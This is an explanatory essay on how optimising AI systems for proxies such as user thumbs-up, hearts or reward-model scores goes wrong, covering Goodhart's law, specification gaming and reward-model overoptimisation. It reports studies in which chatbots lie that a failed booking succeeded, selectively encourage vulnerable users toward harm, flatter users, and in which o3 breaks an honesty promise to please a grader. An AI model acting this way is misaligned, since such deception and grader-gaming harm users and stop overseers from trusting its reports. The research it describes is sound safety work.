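In simulations, training on thumbs-up can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. They let it talk to simulated users, then trained it on the conversations that got especially good or bad reactions. When they repeated this process, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

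In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. The user could not see the failure, and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. Even a careful user could not mark down the false claim, because they could not tell that it was false. In other settings, the chatbot learned to agree with extreme political views, and to leave out the risks when a user was considering something harmful.

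In the most worrying result, a chatbot was trained on simulated therapy conversations in which most users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while behaving properly with everybody else.

A simplified calculation shows why training on user approval leads a chatbot to treat users differently. Suppose that 98% of users approve only of sound advice, and the other 2%, the vulnerable users, approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets approval from 98% of users, while one that tells the two groups apart can get it from all of them. The gain is only two percentage points, but any training method that can detect it will reinforce the difference in treatment. Testers could easily miss this behavior,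 because a random sample of 100 conversations would contain only about two with vulnerable users.

Williams and colleagues made the groups fairly easy to distinguish, since each vulnerable user's background implied that the person was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Real users give subtler clues, but over longer conversations. Other language models played the users and produced the ratings, so the experiment shows what the incentive can lead to, but not how often this happens in practice.

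The researchers tried two remedies, which worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples throughout training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests, which could give its developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped more, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation. The filter is also a proxy, and training can still reward manipulation that the filter misses.

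### The cost of a warmer tone

If hearts mostly reward a warm tone, it matters whether warmth itself does harm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied this without using user reactions in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies and tested the models on questions with known answers.

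The warm models had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The overall average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average increase for each test.

The difference between the warm and original models grew when users revealed something about themselves:

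| The user's message | Extra errors by warm models |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and a statement of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In a message of the last kind, a user might write that they feel down and think the Earth is flat. In the researchers' illustration, the original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model replies with sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

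Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge. Their answers were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average difference only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The best evidence comes from models that the researchers trained the same way on cold, concise versions of the same replies. These did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining itself was not the problem.

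When the researchers first released the study in July 2025, as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, they had trained cold versions of only two models as a control. They added GPT-4o for publication in *Nature*.

Simply telling a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people's own writing may be the source. People who want to be kind often soften the truth, so a model that learns to sound kind may also learn to soften it. Raters who reward warmth over correctness could add to the problem. These experiments don't directly support either idea.

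Han and colleagues published no measure of factual accuracy for Meta's heart-trained chatbots, so their study doesn't show whether the chatbots became less accurate. A loss of accuracy would not be surprising, though, because the heart model rewarded warmth and its scores barely distinguished true statements from false ones.

### Flattery or good listening

Testing for flattery is harder than testing for factual errors, because kindness and flattery can sound alike. Suppose you ask a chatbot about launching a product in March, and it answers, “I can see why March is attractive, but you don't have the budget.” The reply acknowledges your view but disagrees with it, and a test that counts validating phrases may still record it as flattery.

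Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, argue that popular tests make this mistake. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose top comment said yes. They gave each answer one point for each of four signs of flattery, such as validation or indirect language. They also scored its receptiveness, or how much it showed willingness to engage with the other person's view. The two scores correlated at 0.64.

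Some of this overlap is by definition, since both scores count validation and a positive tone. So the researchers also had a language model rewrite the human comments to be more receptive without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the flattery scores rose sharply.

They then showed 200 people original answers alongside receptive versions that still told the person asking that they were in the wrong. On a seven-point scale, people rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals. For chatbots' answers, which were already more receptive, the difference was only 0.13 points. People also thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to the receptive version.

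This is good evidence that the tests penalise something people value. It is weaker evidence that receptive answers help, because a favourable rating is much like a thumbs-up. The participants were also judging criticism of somebody else, and nobody measured whether the answers would have changed the asker's behaviour. But both versions gave the same verdict, so participants could not have preferred the receptive one because it took the asker's side.

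Isley and colleagues propose measuring deference separately from tone. They present the same dispute to a chatbot twice, once in the user's own words and once as a neutral third-person account, and check which answer blames the user more. The score is the share of cases in which the chatbot blames the user more after reading the neutral account, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the chatbot doesn't favour the user.

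Two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, started close to that point, with scores of 0.47 and 0.49. When the researchers told them to be more receptive, the scores rose to 0.56 and 0.54, as the chatbots began to take the user's side. This fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that instructions to be warm can affect what a model says as well as how it says it. But a chatbot can be kind without taking the user's side, at least in moral advice. When the two models wrote an answer first and then revised only its tone, they became much more receptive, but their scores stayed at 0.48 and 0.50.

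The criticism applies to any company that tries to prevent another GPT-4o episode by training against a flattery score. The company would be replacing one proxy with another, and could end up with a chatbot that is curt but no more independent. Ibrahim and colleagues' main result avoids this problem because they counted wrong answers to factual questions.

Users disagree about flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some people tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas, or by pretending to be someone else, to see whether it would still agree. Others, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, wanted the affirmation and found it helpful. These may include the users whom an overly agreeable chatbot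 can harm most, so their approval does not show that the affirmation is good for them.

### Engagement in court

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claim that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the cases rest on consumer protection laws and that prosecutors accuse the company of a “reckless pursuit of profit”. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) notes that the cases follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

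These are allegations, and OpenAI says its protections for young users are among the best in the industry. Its post-mortem on the GPT-4o update supports the narrower claim that the company used thumbs-up as a training signal and that this probably made the chatbot more agreeable. That is different from training it to maximise the time people spend on it, which OpenAI doesn't mention in the post-mortem, though it lists “usage patterns” among the measures it checks before a release.

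A week before the lawsuits, OpenAI had said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The low average is some evidence that ChatGPT doesn't keep most teenagers hooked. But it is weak evidence about the heaviest users, and in Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot learned to treat a group of users differently even when they made up only 2% of the total.

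## How researchers classify the failure: Goodhart's law, specification gaming and their critics

The “I love you” suggestions and the heart-trained chatbots both look like cases of a machine doing what people asked for instead of what they wanted. Researchers have several names for this problem, each based on different assumptions about what went wrong.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a paper on monetary policy, that a pattern found in statistics “will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes”. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the better-known wording, “When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure”, to a 1996 book chapter by Keith Hoskin. Goodhart's own sentence is narrower. It concerns a relationship that held before anyone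 relied on it, so it doesn't cover a measure that never tracked the goal.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort such failures by what breaks the link between the goal G and the metric M. The simplest variant, regressional Goodhart, needs only some noise:

M = G + noise

Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a reply feature for a week and keeps the one with the most clicks. The winner is probably better than average, but it probably also had a lucky week. If usefulness and luck both follow bell curves and vary equally between versions, about half of the winner's lead is luck. The team should still choose the winner, but it should expect the lead to shrink. Manheim and Garrabrant think this effect occurs with every inexact metric.

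In extremal Goodhart, a proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Probability is a decent guide to whether a reply suits an email, since a random jumble of words is very improbable and suits no email. But in the train example, the only two strings more likely than the replies about the train are “Thanks” and “I love you”. A search for the most likely reply ends up at the top of the range, where probability is no longer a good guide.

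Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a metric without changing what made it correlate with the goal. Suppose colleagues who get on well answer each other's emails quickly. A company notices this and nudges everyone to reply within five minutes. Replies get faster, but colleagues don't get on any better.

The adversarial variant requires another person or program with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a supposed case in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the payment. An employer who paid support staff for every email they answered could get a similar result, because tapping “Thanks!” in reply to a complaint would count as an answer.

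### Specification gaming

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, define the term as behaviour that “satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome”. This definition doesn't depend on statistics. The researchers had collected about 60 examples. In one, engineers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The program learned to flip the red block upside down. In another, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, so it went round in circles hitting the same ones.

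The definition covers any behaviour that fits the wording of an objective but misses its purpose, however the behaviour came about. Elsewhere in the same post, though, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent “exploiting a loophole”, which suggests a program that tries things until it finds a gap in the rules. Whether the 2015 prototype counts as specification gaming depends largely on which description one uses.

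Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the algorithm, and they count the choice of training environment as part of the specification. They point out that a stronger algorithm may find an unwanted solution that a weaker one would miss. Stahlberg and Byrne's translation experiment fits this well, since exact search found the empty translations that beam search usually missed.

Learning the objective from people doesn't remove the problem. In one example, people judged from camera images whether a simulated hand had grasped a ball. The program learned to hover the hand between the camera and the ball, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it.

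### When a proxy leaves something out

Many proxies fail because they cover only part of what people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this case mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, each measuring something a person values, and the person's utility rises with every number. A robot maximizes a proxy that rises with some of the numbers and does not depend on the others.

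Raising any of the numbers uses limited resources, so once the robot reaches the limit, it can raise one number only by lowering another. Each number also has a lowest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under these conditions, if the process settles down, every number the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

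Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. To see what happens, suppose that no score can go below zero and that the system starts with low revenue and engagement:

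| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Variety and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Anybody who checked the results halfway would conclude that the proxy was working.

A stronger theorem gives the conditions under which utility falls below any given level. At least one number left out of the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Also, for every level of utility, the states that are feasible and at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that if you keep changing the world in any one direction, it eventually becomes either infeasible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns on everything people value, together with some technical conditions, guarantee this.

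Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts that proxies often fail but argues that compactness is the wrong explanation. In his example, happiness x and beauty y are worth the same, neither can fall below zero, and 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> can't exceed 20. A robot that maximises happiness alone finishes with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. The total therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 if it started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether using the proxy does harm.

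He also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, though a proxy can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad outcomes can get.

Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that something the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and that every achievable state with that thing at its minimum is worse than the present state. If both hold, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. For email, the omitted thing might be the recipient's confidence that replies are sincere. Most people would probably prefer an inbox with no suggestions to one in which no reply could be trusted, however much typing the suggestions saved. This condition is easier to argue about than compactness, and I think it is the better account. But as Neth acknowledges, both conditions describe only the end result of unlimited optimisation,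 not how soon the harm begins.

Both theories fit the 2015 prototype poorly. The probability of a reply is what Neth calls a correlated proxy, a quantity that usually goes along with the things people value, rather than a sum of some of those things with others left out. He shows that the theorem about omitted features can cover correlated proxies too. Even so, the prototype picked replies from a list and didn't use up recipients' trust, or anything else, to raise a probability.

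The proposed remedies are closer to what Google did. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest replacing the proxy at regular intervals. They prove that this can produce steady improvement if each new proxy tracks whatever currently adds the most value for the resources it uses, and if the robot works without waste and slowly enough for people to keep updating the proxy. Google's engineers added a penalty for common replies when the suggestions were too generic, then weakened it when a new system made the suggestions too specific.

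Neth replies that someone who could measure what matters most would hardly need a proxy. His suggestion, "chill optimization", requires only that people can tell whether things are getting better or worse and stop when they get worse. But people don't always stop when they notice signs of a problem. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

### Pushing a reward model too far

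Gao and colleagues measured how far one can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. This would have required an enormous number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored them with the gold model.

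The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score generally continued to rise. The researchers describe both parts of the curve by how far the optimised model has moved from the original. They call this distance d and define it as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. When a program generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best, the gold score is close to

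d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. This is a parabola, which peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the formula is

d(α − β log d)

which peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. The researchers chose the first formula after trying up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For choosing among n answers, d is the square root of (log n − (n − 1)/n). Chai's app, which picked the best of four replies, moved about 0.8 from its original model. Choosing from 1,000 answers gives 2.4, and from 60,000 only 3.2. Picking from a handful of candidates is therefore mild optimisation, and even a very long list doesn't move the replies very far from the original model. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, but it needs a larger d to achieve the same gain.

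Reward models held up better when they were larger or had more data. Those that learned from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model five times as large gained less from optimisation, but it didn't exploit the proxy's errors more. Gao and colleagues also penalised models for drifting from the original, as Meta did with its heart-trained chatbots. Surprisingly, the penalty worked like stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model, though they warn that this could depend on their settings.

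They also explain the curve's shape using Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law. If the proxy differs from the truth only by well-behaved random noise, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, so regressional Goodhart alone can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the optimised answers were unlike those the reward model had learned from.

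Later, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) made the role of noise more precise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure is badly wrong. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where too much optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. A hypothetical example shows why rare errors matter. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives one answer in 10,000 an absurdly high score. A program that picks the best of ten answers will choose such an answer about once in 1,000 attempts, while one that picks the best of 100,000 will almost always choose one. The search is useless if these answers are of average quality and harmful if they are bad.

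The 2022 curves are good evidence that a reward model can be a safe target at first and a harmful one later. They don't show where the peak lies for a real chatbot, because the gold model was also a reward model. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

### Did the prototype have the wrong objective?

Corrado remarked that the system did exactly what Google had trained it to do. One could argue from this that Google had trained the prototype to maximise the wrong measure, since “I love you” scored highest on it but didn't serve the user.

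This argument is flawed because the prototype had both a training objective and a selection rule, and “I love you” ranked first only under the selection rule. The training objective rewarded accurate probabilities and did not require anyone to show users the top-ranked string.

Suggesting "I love you" clearly didn't serve a user writing to a boss. It is less clear that it failed a user writing to a partner, and Google never published how often each case occurred. But the system offered the phrase in reply to almost anything, so the suggestion must have been wrong most of the time.

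So the conclusion doesn't follow if “objective” means the training objective. It is right if “objective” means the whole specification, including the selection rule, but then the mistake is the decision to show the most likely string. One weakness in this defence of the training objective is that the prototype's unpublished probabilities may have overrated stock phrases. The train example shows only that the fault can occur even when the probabilities are good.

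We can go further by changing one part of the system at a time, using the invented numbers from earlier sections:

| Change | Email about the train | Vague email with ten possible topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | “I love you” ranks first | “I love you” ranks first |
| Same model, three random draws | At least one reply about the train 99.7% of the time | At least one reply on the right topic 23% of the time |
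| More accurate probabilities, same information | “I love you” ranks first | “I love you” ranks first |
| Model can tell partners from flatmates | “I love you” for partners, “Thanks” for flatmates | The same |
| Training quiz from 2017 | A reply about the train ranks first | A specific reply ranks first, but on the right topic only one time in ten |

Drawing replies at random removes the fault from the train email, which is strong evidence that the selection rule was at least part of the cause. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, and that optimising too hard takes a system away from what is typical. For the vague email, however, random draws mostly replace “I love you” with confident answers to questions that nobody asked, so the user still has nothing to send.

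A better model would only partly fix the mistake. More accurate probabilities change nothing if the model has the same information. If its input also included who is writing to whom, it would stop suggesting “I love you” to the flatmates. But as with the apples and oranges, the next most likely reply would take its place, in this case “Thanks”, which at 2% is still twice as likely as any single reply about the train.

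Enough information to concentrate the probability on a single wording would help. If the model also had this user's old emails, and she nearly always answered such messages with “OK, see you at eight”, that reply might have a probability of 20% and rank first, with the same training objective and selection rule. So the critics are right that a sufficiently well-informed model wouldn't have made this error. But no email contains everything that determines the answer, and if the user hasn't decided whether she is free on Friday, there is no answer yet for the program to find.

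Changing the training objective works too, as the 2017 quiz shows. Training on clicks would probably also have removed “I love you”, because few people would tap it in an email to their boss. For the vague email, a system trained this way might well have suggested “Got it”. But Google fixed the prototype by adjusting the scores, without changing what the network learned, so a new training objective wasn't necessary.

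The failure therefore came from a combination of a model with limited information, many wordings for each good answer, and a rule that selected the top-scoring string. Removing any one of these can remove the symptom for some emails. I mostly blame the selection rule, because it was the easiest part to change and it fails even when everything else works perfectly.

The training objective really is wrong in a separate sense, but “I love you” is poor evidence for it. A perfect predictor of what people write would also predict the hasty “Looks good!” that somebody regrets a week later. This problem is closer to what Vinyals and Le meant by the wrong objective, and neither random sampling nor a better model would fix it.

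The last objection is that nothing in the prototype searched for a loophole. The beam search looked for high-probability strings, but it followed a fixed procedure that didn't change in response to the results. No reward reinforced the suggestion, whereas the Lego robot flipped the block because flipping had earned points. The case still fits the wording of Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming, since the suggestion satisfied “show a likely reply” but missed the purpose. It is therefore defensible to call it specification gaming, but not reward hacking, because there was no reward.

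The failure also fits Goodhart's original law poorly. Nobody changed how they wrote emails because Google was predicting them. Probability had always been an unreliable guide to suitability among the most probable replies, and the search exposed this.

### The hearts are a better example

The same argument works much better for Meta's chatbots. Training did maximise a score that included predicted hearts, users did give more hearts, and answering a greeting with a goodbye helped nobody. Han and colleagues also actually changed the objective, varying only the weight on hearts. Farewells became more common as the weight increased, so the objective caused them.

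Random sampling would offer little protection, because training had changed the probabilities being sampled. Improving the reward model might not help either. A model that predicted hearts perfectly would still favour farewells if people tend to tap a heart as they leave. It would need to estimate how many hearts a farewell causes, rather than how many accompany it. If a good conversation leads to both the farewell and the heart, this is causal Goodhart, and adding farewells to bad conversations won't improve them.

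The case also falls outside what Gao and colleagues studied. Their curves show a proxy score diverging from the judgements it was supposed to predict. Meta's reward model predicted hearts fairly well, but hearts were a flawed target. Larger reward models and more data, which helped in the 2022 experiments, would therefore help much less here.

The omitted-features model also fits reasonably well. Short replies have limited room, and follow-up questions became rarer as farewells became more common. But helpfulness and safety stayed in the objective, so nothing drove them to their minimum. The most heavily trained chatbot was worse but still usable.

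### When a model pursues the score itself

The farewells could have spread without any part of the chatbot representing hearts. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, or taking unintended actions that earn a high reward, from reward-seeking, or reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. The boat going in circles hacked its reward without seeking it, because the program had no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking. For example, it might consider cheating on a coding test, conclude that the grader would catch it, and solve the problem properly.

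Evolutionary biology has an equation for how a trait spreads when it merely accompanies success. The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average into selection, which depends on how the trait varies with success, and transmission, which covers changes within each lineage. The selection part is

Cov(success, trait) / average success

For example, the trait could be “contains a farewell”, with success measured in hearts. Farewells made up 0.72% of the baseline's replies. If each earned twice the average number of hearts, and one round of training copied replies in proportion to their hearts, selection would add 0.72% × (2 − 1), doubling the share to 1.44%. A second round would bring it to about 2.8%. Meta's most heavily trained chatbot had the same share, but this is a coincidence, since real training doesn't copy replies in this way.

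*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to a language model learning to solve school maths problems. The researchers followed features of the network's internal activity and trained only the later layers, so the features could change only through selection. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which it later moved, although the size of the change was harder to predict. The experiment is small, but it supports the idea that a habit can spread because it occurs alongside rewarded behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It aims to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause as well as the behaviour.

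Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) therefore tests cases where the two conflict. It trains two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, and the other swaps these preferences. The more the copies' behaviour differs in line with what each learned about the grader, the more reward-seeking the model is. The researchers used training rather than stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test.

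They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
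| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that honesty was rewarded, so it wasn't simply more dishonest. A similar trend appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, though its strength varied between tests. When the documents described conflicts between users and developers, with no grader involved, the model's preferences changed comparatively little during training. This control makes it less likely that the late version had just become better at absorbing documents.

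Training a model to cheat on tests had a larger effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Reward hacking and reward-seeking are different, but training a model to do the first can evidently encourage the second.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that training can favour reasoning about what the grader wants over simple habits, because such reasoning earns reward in many kinds of task, while most habits do so in only a few. *Physics of RL* develops this idea in a mathematical toy model, where more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant. For a simpler example, suppose that each task has its own useful habit, that every habit starts out a million times as common as reasoning about the grader, and that each round of training doubles whatever earned the reward. After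 40 rounds on one task, the habit and the reasoning have both doubled 40 times, so the habit is still a million times as common. If the 40 rounds are spread evenly over ten tasks, each habit doubles only four times, while reasoning about the grader still doubles 40 times and overtakes them all.

The evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. Meinke, who also worked on the o3 study, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning alone isn't enough to produce it and that the amount or variety of training may matter, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't undermine the o3 result.

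None of this could apply to the 2015 prototype, which received no reward and had no grader to learn about. Habit seems the more likely explanation for the heart-trained chatbots, since a chatbot can say “bye” without reasoning about hearts. Højmark and colleagues also suggest that reward-seeking can depend on context, and that a model might use rough rules for pleasing users in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training.

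Meta could find out by adapting their test. It would teach one copy of the chatbot that users give hearts to brief factual answers, and another that they give hearts to affectionate ones. If both copies kept saying “Bye! Sending Love!” to people who had just said hello, the farewell would be a habit left over from training. If the first copy stopped saying it, the chatbot would have learned to seek the hearts themselves.
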